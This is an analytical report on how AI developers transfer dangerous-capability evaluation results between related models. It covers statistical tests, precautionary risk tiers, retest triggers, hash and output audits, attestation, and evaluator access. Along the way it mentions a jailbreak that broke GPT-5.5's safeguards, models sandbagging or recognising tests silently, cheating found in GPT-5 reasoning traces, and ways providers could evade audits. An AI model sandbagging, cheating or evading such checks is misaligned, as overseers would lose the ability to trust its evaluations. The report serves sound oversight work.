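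Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that Google's assessments found no meaningful new capabilities or material increases over 3.7 Flash in the risk domains. Google is therefore "confident" that the new model is unlikely to reach any critical or tracked level. The card does not describe those assessments or give a result for any domain. Google had run extra cyber tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, citing the cyber alert threshold. That reason still applied to 3.8 Flash, and the CBRN alert was another reason for extra testing, but the card mentions no extra tests in either domain.

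Google described the model's general ability differently to customers, promising "significant improvements" over 3.7 Flash in software engineering, agent tasks and multi-step reasoning in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. The table gives some of the published scores. Those for coding, banking and academic questions come from Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*. For the two biology tests, the older model's scores come from its own model card and the newer model's from IntuitionLabs' *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a secondary source.

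| Test | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 81.6% | 90.8% | +9.2 |
| SWE-Atlas (coding) | 48.0% | 51.9% | +3.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 60.4% | 61.6% | +1.2 |
| τ³-bench Banking (agent tasks) | 30.9% | 38.1% | +7.2 |
| BioMysteryBench, problems that humans find difficult | 43.5% | 56.5% | +13.0 |
| LABBench2 (biology research tasks) | 82.1% | 86.2% | +4.1 |
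| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 45.7% | 45.4% | −0.3 |

A model can improve at building software without becoming more useful to an attacker, so better coding does not contradict the safety claim. The flat score on academic questions also suggests that 3.8 Flash knows about as much as its predecessor. But Google attributes the coding and reasoning gains partly to "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity", and cyber offence is one of the risk domains. The training may have concentrated on defence, or it may have improved skills that Google's attack tests do not measure. Google does not explain in the card or the announcement how training in a risk domain could improve the model's other work without materially improving it in that domain.

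The 3.8 card doesn't describe that training. For the training data, it refers readers to the 3.7 card, which refers them to the 3.6 card, and so on through 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro.

The biology scores raise a similar problem. The successor to a model that had just set off the CBRN alert gained 13 points on BioMysteryBench, which tests reasoning about biological data. That skill is related to producing a weapon, but different enough that a large gain might not change the CBRN risk. Under the EU rule, a company with such scores would have to show that the test was irrelevant to the risk or that the increase did not matter.

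These scores are too imprecise to establish how much the model improved. Google's card lists 3.7 Flash at 85.8% on Terminal-bench 2.1, while the developer's guide lists 81.6%, so the improvement on that test is either 5.0 or 9.2 points. According to IntuitionLabs, the testing company Vals AI measured 81.3% for 3.8 Flash, far below Google's figure. Differences in harness or settings could explain both gaps.

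Google also says that 3.8 Flash "works harder", meaning that it takes more reasoning steps and calls its tools repeatedly. Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, relays an estimate that the model uses about 30% more output tokens per task. The AI Security Institute found that larger token budgets raise success rates in cyber tasks, so this change could matter in cyber, the domain where 3.7 Flash had set off an alert. If Google stopped testing 3.7 Flash while its scores were still rising, Google's estimate of *R* was too low from the start.

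Google's claim may well be true, but its card gives no figure for the gain or the remaining room. Readers therefore cannot check from the card whether the gain was small, or whether it was smaller than the remaining room. Google could support the claim by running the 3.7 Flash cyber challenges and expert scenarios on both models and publishing the paired scores.

### The same model with different safeguards

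Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. When two products share parameters, the developer can assess their capability once and does not have to compare benchmark scores. An outside evaluator with enough access could verify in minutes that the parameters match by comparing hashes of the two parameter files. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the hash.

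Results from testing a model with its safeguards off also apply to the protected version, because they indicate what a user could get by breaking those safeguards. The argument does not work in reverse, because a low score from testing only the protected version may reflect refusals and is therefore weak evidence of what either version can do.

The two versions also belong in the same risk tier when a developer defines its tiers by what a model could do without safeguards, as Google does. Safeguards matter for the release decision: to release one version widely and the other only to selected customers, the developer must show that the public version's safeguards hold and that nobody else can reach the less protected version. A jailbreak like the one AISI's experts developed for GPT-5.5 shows that the safeguards don't hold, and a stolen account could let an outsider use the less protected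 version. If either version is trained further, the developer can no longer treat the two as the same model.

Google's September release came close to this pattern. Google released 3.8 Flash Cyber alongside 3.8 Flash, with looser cyber safeguards, and made it available only to vetted defenders, such as government authorities and operators of critical infrastructure. Google describes the two as variants with a "shared core" and "the same foundational intelligence", which is a weaker claim than saying that their parameters are identical.

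The results for Flash Cyber are the nearest thing to public evidence of what the core of 3.8 Flash can do in cyber security. Google reports that Flash Cyber performs at the level of leading models on CyberGym, a standard test of finding software flaws. On an internal test in 20 programming languages, it succeeded more than 70% of the time, which Google calls "an impressive leap" over its earlier models. One Google team used it to find a critical flaw in under two hours, although such research normally takes months.

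These are the company's own figures, and they don't refute its claim about 3.8 Flash. Google's CyberGym comparison uses 3.5 Flash Cyber as the earlier model, not 3.7 Flash, so much of the progress may predate the August assessment. Flash Cyber may have had special training that 3.8 Flash lacks. Google also says it prioritized fixing flaws over exploiting them. But attackers need to find flaws too, and someone who broke the safeguards on 3.8 Flash might get much of the same skill. Google could have addressed this by publishing one set of cyber results for the shared core, with safeguards off, next to those for 3.7 Flash.

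### Assuming the higher tier as a precaution

A developer that cannot rule out that a model has reached a risk tier can treat the model as if it had. OpenAI began doing this in 2025. In April, it determined that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach "High" in any of its three categories: biological and chemical capability, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. In July, it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied that tier's safeguards anyway. In August, it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

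Placing a model in a higher tier as a precaution takes much less evidence than a rule-out claim, because the developer can admit that its tests leave the question open. It still has to show that the higher tier's safeguards are good enough for a model that really belongs there. If the model turns out to be weaker than assumed, the mistake burdens the company and the users who meet unnecessary refusals, rather than harming potential victims.

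A developer can also easily apply a precautionary tier to a model's successor. If the earlier model already has High safeguards, the developer can give the successor the same ones without proving that either model has reached the High tier. Nobody has to decide whether the successor is materially more capable, as long as it stays below the next tier up.

The argument can fail because that condition may not hold. Treating a model as High does not show that it is below Critical, so the developer still needs a rule-out claim for Critical and all the elicitation required to support it. When successive models are rated High as a precaution, the unchanged label can hide steady growth in their capabilities.

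Rating a model High as a precaution also makes later comparisons harder. If OpenAI never established whether ChatGPT agent had reached High, then showing that another model is no more capable than ChatGPT agent does not show whether that model has reached High. Before a developer can use a model rated this way to justify a lower rating for another, it has to measure whether the first model reached the threshold.

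In one case, Google at first could not rule out that a model had reached the critical capability level (CCL) for CBRN, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. The model was Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for longer reasoning. Google DeepMind formally labels this uncertainty "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards appropriate to it.

A verdict carries over from one model to another only if the developer judges both against the same version of its tiers. Deep Think had also reached the CBRN alert threshold. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did significantly better on a set of biology benchmarks and about the same on a virology test, yet Google found that it had not reached the threshold. Between the two assessments, Google had revised its framework to weigh expected real-world harm as well as capability. The revision may be an improvement, but it means that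 "below the alert threshold" did not mean the same thing for both models.

A developer can argue that a model is below a risk tier because it is less capable than a reference model, but only if the reference model is itself below that tier. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cyber security, so a model can be weaker than Astra and still be Critical. When OpenAI later had to assign cyber tiers to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, a comparison with Astra alone could not have placed either of them below Critical. To check a lower rating for such a model, a reviewer should look for direct test results or a close comparison with a model that OpenAI had already shown to be below Critical. If neither exists, the consistent precaution is to treat the model as Critical.

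### When a developer has to test again

All these arguments let a developer postpone a full assessment for as long as its company policy allows. The rules on how long that can be have become less mechanical over time.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute measures training effort, counting better algorithms as well as more computing power. The second version, from 2024, began with a preliminary check on whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had been through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that description if automated tests in the risk domains indicated a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had built up. Anthropic used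 calendar time for the second criterion because it had no better way to measure such improvements.

The calendar rule was crude, but anyone could check it from public release dates. Version 3, from 2026, replaces both numbers with Anthropic's judgement of whether a new model is significantly more capable than the models it has already covered publicly. Outsiders can still tell when a regular Risk Report is late, but they have no comparable way to tell if Anthropic has set the threshold for "significantly" too high.

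OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards report does not address. It covers every new frontier model. It also covers smaller updates and distilled models (small models trained on the output of larger ones) if their capability rises unexpectedly, which a developer can discover only by running some tests on every update. A change in how people can use an existing model, such as permission to fine-tune it, can also count. Including such changes captures risks that a benchmark comparison would miss.

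Under Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the trigger was meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. In April 2026, Google added a second condition, that the gain could undermine the case for accepting the risk. To check the first condition, Google considers the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores. For the second, it "may" run light versions of its tests in the risk domains.

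There is a good case for the second condition, because a model that has only become better at reading charts does not need weeks of testing by weapons experts. But the developer now has to judge whether a gain matters for a risk domain before running the tests that would show whether it does. The light tests that could inform this judgement are optional. In the 3.8 Flash card, Google combines the two conditions by stating that there was no material increase "with respect to the domains". A large general gain therefore triggers a new assessment only if Google decides that it extends to one of those domains.

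An earlier dispute involved the same kind of judgement. Google launched an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think with much higher benchmark scores and no safety results. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that companies that disclose nothing escape the scrutiny given to those that disclose risks. According to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google said that the increase did not trigger its framework's requirements, but that it had done additional safety testing and would share the results soon. Google may have applied its rule correctly, but outsiders learned of the tests only after people complained.

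Returning to fixed time and compute triggers would not have solved the problem of 3.8 Flash. The model appeared three weeks after a full assessment, so a six-month limit would not have applied yet, and a developer can improve a model through further training without using four times the effective compute. A trigger based on the remaining margin would have covered it. Under such a rule, once a model reaches an alert threshold in a domain, the developer tests every stronger successor in that domain and publishes the results. Google came close to this in May and July, when it ran extra cyber tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash because the alert threshold had been reached, but it published only the verdicts. For 3.8 Flash, the rule would have required new tests in cyber offence and CBRN, but not in the domains where 3.7 Flash had stayed below the alert threshold.

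## Testing whether two models are similar enough

A developer that wants to apply one model's result to another usually starts by comparing their benchmark scores. Suppose the assessed model solves 50 of 100 cyber tasks, and its successor solves 60 of 100 different tasks of the same kind. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the developer can truthfully report no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 24, so the successor may be no better or much better.

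A significance test assumes the models are equal unless the data contradict that, so a developer hoping to find "no difference" could run fewer tasks. Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own workings, notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will look significant. In neither case can a reviewer learn from the test's verdict how large the increase in capability could be.

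### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. With dangerous capabilities the worry is that the new model is better, so the developer fixes a margin *d* in advance and tests whether the increase is smaller than that:

H₀: *p*(new) − *p*(reference) ≥ *d*

H₁: *p*(new) − *p*(reference) < *d*

Here *p* is a model's success rate. The starting assumption (H₀) is now that the new model's success rate is higher by at least *d*, and the developer needs evidence to reject it. The developer calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase and passes the new model only if that bound is below *d*. In the example above, the bound is about 21 points, so the successor fails with a margin of five points. Running fewer tasks would widen the interval and make the test harder to pass.

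The price is a large number of tasks. If both models succeed about half the time, the number of independent tasks that each must attempt is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² = 6.18 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,240

The figure 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of passing a model that is really five points better than its reference, and 0.842 gives a model equal to its reference an 80% chance of passing.

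The number of tasks needed depends heavily on the true difference between the models. To show that any gain is below five points, the developer needs about 310 tasks per model if the new model is really five points weaker, as a smaller sibling might be, but about 3,430 if it is really two points stronger, as a slightly improved flagship might be.

### Running both models on the same tasks

Part of the noise in the first example comes from the tasks, since one model may have drawn an easier set. If both models attempt the same tasks, that part cancels out. The remaining noise depends on *q*, the share of tasks on which exactly one model succeeds. If there is no true difference between the models, the formula becomes *n* = 6.18 × *q* / *d*².

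| Share of tasks on which the results differ | Tasks needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|
| 50% (the models' results are unrelated) | 1,237 |
| 30% | 742 |
| 20% | 495 |
| 10% | 248 |

Closely related models should disagree less often, but *q* cannot fall to zero while each model's own results vary between runs. GPT-5's results varied between runs on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of passing each of those tasks, two runs of the same model would differ on about 17% of all tasks, and the developer would need about 410 tasks. Running each task several times reduces this noise, but it does not reduce the disagreement that arises because different tasks are hard for different models.

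A paired test requires the developer to keep each result linked to its task. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning in language models, the researchers kept the results for 5,000 items but had not linked them across conditions. They therefore could not run a paired test, even though it would have needed no further model calls, and they describe their finding of equivalence as only suggestive. A reviewer should ask for a file with one row per task and one column per model, not just an average for each model.

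Few dangerous-capability suites are large enough even with pairing. With 100 tasks and 20% disagreement, the smallest margin a developer could test with the same power is about 11 points. With 13 tasks, the number in Google's newer set of hard cyber challenges, that margin is about 31 points.

A model that is similar enough is even less likely to pass when it must pass on every one of several benchmarks, as the EU rule requires. If an equal model has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. To bring the overall chance back to 80%, the developer would need about 2,250 unpaired tasks per model in each benchmark. This extra work gives developers a reason to choose few benchmarks, so a reviewer should find out who chose them and when.

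### Choosing the margin

A wider margin makes the test easier to pass. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, compared how the same models did in the two languages. Paired tests on 900 puzzles found a statistically significant difference for four of the 12 models, of up to 4.8 points. Yet all 12 passed an equivalence test, which is the two-sided version of a non-inferiority test, with a margin of ten points. With a margin of five, a gap of 4.8 points would have failed. A ten-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but it would be useless for a model eight points below a risk tier, because a score high enough to reach the tier would still be within the margin.

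Some researchers derive the margin from the sample. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) looked for the smallest margin at which its test had over 90% power. This is sensible for finding out what a study can detect, but as a safety rule it would allow wider margins for smaller samples. For a safety claim, the margin has to be based on the distance between the reference model and the tier, minus an allowance for error in measuring both.

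*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids choosing a margin by reporting the tightest one the data support. A developer could likewise publish the upper bound on the increase, such as "at most 7 points." Readers could then compare that bound with the margin they consider safe.

The same margin in percentage points also means different things at different success rates. Results vary less near 0% or 100%, so a test needs fewer tasks there. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used 1,037 questions from a law-school admission test, on which most of the leading models scored 92–99%, to check for equivalence within two points. Its other set, with 77 questions, was too small. On dangerous tasks, models often have low success rates. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, about 235 unpaired tasks per model are enough for a five-point margin, but a five-point increase would double its success rate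 and halve the average number of attempts an attacker needs per success. At low success rates, the developer should therefore also set a limit on the ratio between the two models' success rates.

### Predicting danger from general capability

A developer that lacks the tasks for a direct comparison may argue from general capability instead. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a one-factor model describes this with a single number for each AI model:

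score of model *i* on test *j* = *aⱼ* + *bⱼ* × *gᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*

Here *gᵢ* is the general capability of AI model *i*, *aⱼ* reflects how easy test *j* is, and *bⱼ* is how strongly scores on that test rise with general capability. The residual *eᵢⱼ* is the part of the score that general capability does not explain, such as the effect of heavy training in one field. The developer estimates *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* from models tested on both general and dangerous capabilities, then predicts the dangerous-capability score of a model that has been tested only on general ones.

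Suppose the predicted score is 30, the residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8, and the risk tier begins at 40. The 95% interval is 30 ± 1.96 × 8, or about 14 to 46, so the prediction does not rule out the tier. The model has about an 11% chance of scoring above 40. For the whole interval to fall below 40, the predicted score would have to be about 24 or lower, or the standard deviation about 5 or less.

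Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats *a*, *b* and *g* as known exactly. The developer estimates them from a limited number of models, and a new flagship often lies beyond the range of those models.

Two models with the same general score *g* can still have very different dangerous scores. If their residuals are unrelated, the difference between their dangerous scores has a standard deviation of 8 × √2, or about 11 points, and can easily reach 22. Siblings trained on similar data probably share much of their residual. With a correlation of 0.9 between the residuals, 95% of differences would fall within about 7 points. An argument from general capability therefore depends heavily on that correlation, which a developer could estimate by publishing both kinds of score for several earlier pairs of siblings.

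In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) argues that a model may score below the frontier on general tests and still be able to help with cyber or nuclear attacks. He wants regulators to use safety benchmarks alongside capability scores, but he does not measure how far dangerous capabilities differ from what general scores predict. His plan to save money also relies partly on general capability, since it reserves the more expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. A model below the threshold could therefore have a dangerous skill and go untested, unless its intended use triggered the tests.

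The more favourable evidence comes from *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a model by its level in each of four cognitive domains, and reports that profiles of this kind have predicted performance on unfamiliar tasks. A profile with four levels should predict performance better than a single score. But general performance on unfamiliar tasks is not the same as skill with weapons, and progress within a risk domain can be uneven. For example, Gemini 3 Pro improved on its predecessor in biology but not in virology.

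General scores are still useful when the predicted score is far below the tier. For example, a predicted score of 5 with the same residuals would put the model well below a tier at 40. If the predicted score is close to the tier, the developer has to run the dangerous-capability test.

### Changes that can break the similarity

Developers often support a claim that two models are similar by describing what they changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort changes by whether they can alter a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning, distillation, compression and removing knowledge can alter it, while storing the model in another file format or computing the same outputs by a faster method cannot. Better prompts, tools and sampling methods don't change the model itself but may improve its performance.

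They propose measuring the change in behaviour in two ways. The first compares the two capability profiles, by default adding up the absolute changes in the four domains. The second compares answers question by question, with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means both models always give the same answer with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

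Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the profiles because they are asking when the law should treat a modified model as a new one. This preference is a weakness when the aim is to carry over a safety result. By their own account, a profile may barely change when a model improves at only a few specific tasks, and an attacker may need only a few. Adding up absolute changes also treats a loss of skill like a gain. CAPA, too, would show only a small change if a model matched the original on every question up to some level of difficulty and then did far better at the next level. A reviewer who cares about risk should look at the largest *increase* in any relevant domain and examine the hardest tasks separately.

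**Further training and fine-tuning.** Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that bounds how much a given amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. This weakens a developer's argument that two models are similar because one received only a little more training. Even a little fine-tuning in one field can change a model's behaviour in others. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples of code. After a single pass through the data, which took 42 training steps, their statistical test could distinguish the new version from the old one more than half the time by how it continued Wikipedia passages. A detectable change like this is not necessarily dangerous.

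**Distillation.** A distilled model may keep dangerous skills from the larger model it learned from, even though it is usually weaker overall. Being less capable overall is therefore not enough to show that the larger model's results apply to it. If the training data came mainly from cyber security, the distilled model might keep most of the larger model's skill in that area and lose much of its skill elsewhere. The reviewer needs to know which larger model the developer used and what the training data covered.

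**Compression.** Developers compress a model by storing its parameters at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested five open models before and after compression to an 8-bit format. Scores on a broad knowledge test moved by less than half a point. On a mathematics test, four of the models' scores changed by less than 1.5 points, but Llama-3-8B's fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. The larger Llama-3-70B's score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 29.6% to 33.2%. The exact sizes of these changes are somewhat uncertain, because each test had only four runs and all four runs of the compressed Llama-3-8B produced the same mathematics score. In general, compression is more likely to weaken a model than to strengthen it, so if testing rules out a dangerous capability in the full model, it is fairly safe to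 apply that result to the compressed version. The argument is much weaker if a developer tests the compressed version and releases the full one.

**Tools and longer reasoning** can raise a model's capability without changing its parameters. In AISI's cyber tests, increasing the token budget alone let the best models reliably complete tasks about seven times as long. A developer that gives an old model a larger token budget or a new tool may therefore need new tests, even though the model itself is unchanged.

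**Altered safeguards.** Pacchiardi and colleagues note that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. Safeguards are an exception in practice, because a user who gets past a refusal gains access to skills the model already has. A result from a helpful-only version should therefore still hold after the filters change, but even a modest loosening could invalidate a result from the version with safeguards.

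### When the tested version is not the released one

Training often continues while evaluators work, so the checkpoint they test may differ from the version customers get, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro. Applying the results to the released version is therefore a transfer claim, with the tested checkpoint as the reference model, though reports seldom present it that way.

On AISI's Cooling Tower range, Mythos Preview never succeeded, while the newer checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first version also had ten attempts, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.21, so this large change would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

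A developer that has tested a checkpoint already has half of a paired comparison. It can run the released version on the same tasks, in the same harness, and publish the upper bound on the increase. If it cannot repeat everything, it should start with the tasks that the checkpoint almost solved, where a small improvement would show first. It should report that result separately, because tasks chosen this way do not give a fair estimate of the average gain.

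### Checking identity with a file hash

A developer may instead claim that the tested and released models are the same. The easiest check is to compare hashes of their parameter files. A hash reveals nothing useful about the parameters, so the developer can give one to an evaluator before testing begins and produce a second at release.

Even large models can be hashed without serious difficulty. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how to hash a large model in parallel on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run it. In the system proposed in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the software hashes the parameters once at startup and reuses the result for every later answer. That hash covers both the base model and a small add-on trained separately, which matters because a developer can change a model's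 behaviour through an add-on without changing the main file.

A matching hash proves that two files are identical. It does not cover the system prompt, filters, tools or token budget unless the developer hashes those too. Different hashes are weak evidence that two models behave differently, since converting a file to another format changes its hash but not the model's behaviour. The check also doesn't show which file is being used to serve customers. To find that out, an auditor has to examine the model's outputs or the machines it runs on.

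### Comparing outputs

Gao and colleagues designed their test for customers who suspect that a service is not running the model it advertises. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, collects several answers to each, and counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token or character. This count is the similarity, and the distance between the two sources is

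average similarity within source A + average similarity within source B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both sources run the same model, answers from A resemble answers from B as closely as they resemble other answers from A, and the distance is close to zero. The auditor then calculates how often a distance as large as the observed one would arise by chance.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test caught a range of alterations, including compression and watermarking, with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 did not match the parameters Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every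 test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that nobody shared the results with any provider before publication.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT. But an evaluator with access before release could save a set of answers from the tested version and later compare them with answers from the public service. Gao and colleagues suggest the same method for detecting changes in a service over time.

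The test measures how much two models differ, not how dangerous they are. Across the services that Gao and colleagues examined on a coding benchmark, the measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. A pass is also weak evidence that two models are the same, because the test assumes they are equal and checks for evidence against it. The comparison at the start of this section failed for the same reason. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on "shadow" services claiming to offer well-known models, warns against treating a pass as certification, since it covers only the prompts sampled.

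A provider can cheat in several ways. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when a provider used a compressed model for only a fifth of the answers. For smaller models, it usually caught compression less than 20% of the time even when the provider swapped every answer, far below the original paper's median. A provider could also recognise the audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The probabilities a model assigns to each token reveal more than its text, but many services do not disclose them, and they vary slightly with hardware and software.

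Later tests use fewer queries. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports higher detection rates than the earlier method at the same number of queries. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Honest providers also change a model's outputs through temperature settings, repetition penalties and default system prompts. *API-TAIL* scores how unlikely each answer would be from the claimed model, adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look unusual.

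With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When the researchers swapped 10% of the answers, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, while both earlier tests detected none in the main comparisons. The researchers work for the company that developed the method, so an independent trial would be useful.

Mei and colleagues' method did worst in the case most relevant here, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. On long answers, it caught the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers were swapped. Two checkpoints of one model could be at least as hard to tell apart. Replacing every answer would give an auditor more evidence, but the method is designed to tolerate shifts that affect every answer, and Mei and colleagues report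 no detection rates for swaps of more than 25% of answers. The method also raised an alarm in 79–99% of audits of a service that openly adds its own system prompt, so an evaluator who tested a model without the public system prompt should expect a false alarm.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware can supply firmer proof. Some processors include a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area whose memory the owner of the machine cannot read. The chip signs a record of what the enclave has loaded, and outsiders can check the signature. This is attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it to tie a test result to one exact model:

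1. The auditor loads encrypted test code and questions into an enclave, and the developer loads encrypted parameters. Neither sees the other's material.
2. The enclave runs the test and signs a record containing the result and the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The record goes into a public log.
3. When the developer later serves the model from an enclave, the software compares its hash with the log and stops if they differ. Users receive a signed record with each answer.

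This would settle whether the tested model is the released one and stop a developer from secretly changing the test. The prototype is far from frontier scale, though. It ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to 4 bits, on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. At that speed, a model would need more than a year and a half to generate the 100 million tokens that AISI allows for one attempt at a cyber range.

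Compression also makes it harder to apply one model's results to another. Schnabl and colleagues let the enclave certify that a compressed model came from a particular full model, so that others can accept the audit of one as an approximation for the other. But the certificate proves only where the compressed model came from. In their test, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a knowledge benchmark and the full model 58.9%, although a difference in context size accounts for part of the gap. An audit of a compressed model could therefore understate what the full model can do and wrongly rule out a dangerous capability.

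GPUs with enclaves avoid most of the slowdown. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on a single Nvidia H100, the enclave reduced output speed by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one. Larger models are harder to run this way. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), current GPU enclaves do not work across several GPUs, which limits them to small, bounded checks, and attackers may extract secrets by measuring power use or timing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that Nvidia does not claim protection against sophisticated physical tampering, which matters when the audited party controls the building that houses the machines. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

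Customers of the leading developers cannot currently use attestation. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that Anthropic and OpenAI document no such service, and that Google sells enclaves to its cloud customers but does not offer them for queries to Gemini. An evaluator who wants to confirm which model the public is using therefore has to persuade the developer to hash the parameters on the machines that serve the model, and to let an independent observer watch.

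## The access, time and information that outside evaluators receive

Before a model's release, outside evaluators can test only the versions the developer gives them, for as long as the developer allows. Some get a few days, while others get several weeks, a version with fewer safeguards and answers to confidential questions. Two evaluators can therefore both report finding no dangerous capability even though one had a much better chance of finding it.

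### What each kind of access can establish

An evaluator with ordinary query access sends prompts to the model and reads the answers. One success, such as a working exploit, proves that the model can do a task, but failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who have only the public product may reach rate limits before they have made enough attempts for reliable statistics.

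Reasoning traces help evaluators find out why a model failed or succeeded. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning traces and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review also found many cases of cheating. Traces alone can't establish whether a model is underperforming on purpose, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

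A helpful-only version of a model helps evaluators tell whether it can't do a task or is refusing to, but evaluators of the same model do not always get the same version. SecureBio's version of GPT-5.5 refused more often than the one the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested, so a low score from the Center would have been stronger evidence of inability than a low score from SecureBio.

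Fine-tuning access lets evaluators train the model further on data they choose. This can bring back skills that safety training has hidden, so it gives a better estimate of the model's maximum capability. It matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or download, since attackers could do the same.

The simplest form of access to a model's internals is access to log-probabilities, which indicate how likely the model is to produce each token. If a model gives a particular short answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the answer's probability directly. This is much less useful for a long cyber attack, which a model could carry out in many different ways. Deeper access includes activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. Researchers can train a small detector,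 called a probe, to look for signs of sandbagging in these numbers. Such methods have worked best on open models, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed one by January 2026.

Information about how a model was trained helps an evaluator interpret its score, because it shows whether the developer kept hazardous material out of the training data and whether that data included the test questions.

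Comparing the evaluator's results with the developer's own can reveal a conflict. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A yes-or-no statement like this tells the evaluator whether the results conflict, but full transcripts would also let the evaluator judge the quality of the developer's test.

Developers and evaluators disagree about how much access, time and information an assessment needs. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, and says a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough when outsiders apply their own methods. That may be enough to test what ordinary users will experience, but it is not enough to support a rule-out claim, as SecureBio's trouble with refusals showed. Evaluators also can't always tell which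 information is necessary before seeing some of it.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three Access Levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, reasoning traces, and a switch for the filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | All activations and other internal signals, fine-tuning towards any objective, and full access to the filters |
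| Training data | Excluded topics, dangerous topics included, and fields covered by later training | Nothing more | Detailed contents, and how the developer selected and filtered them |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations and sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
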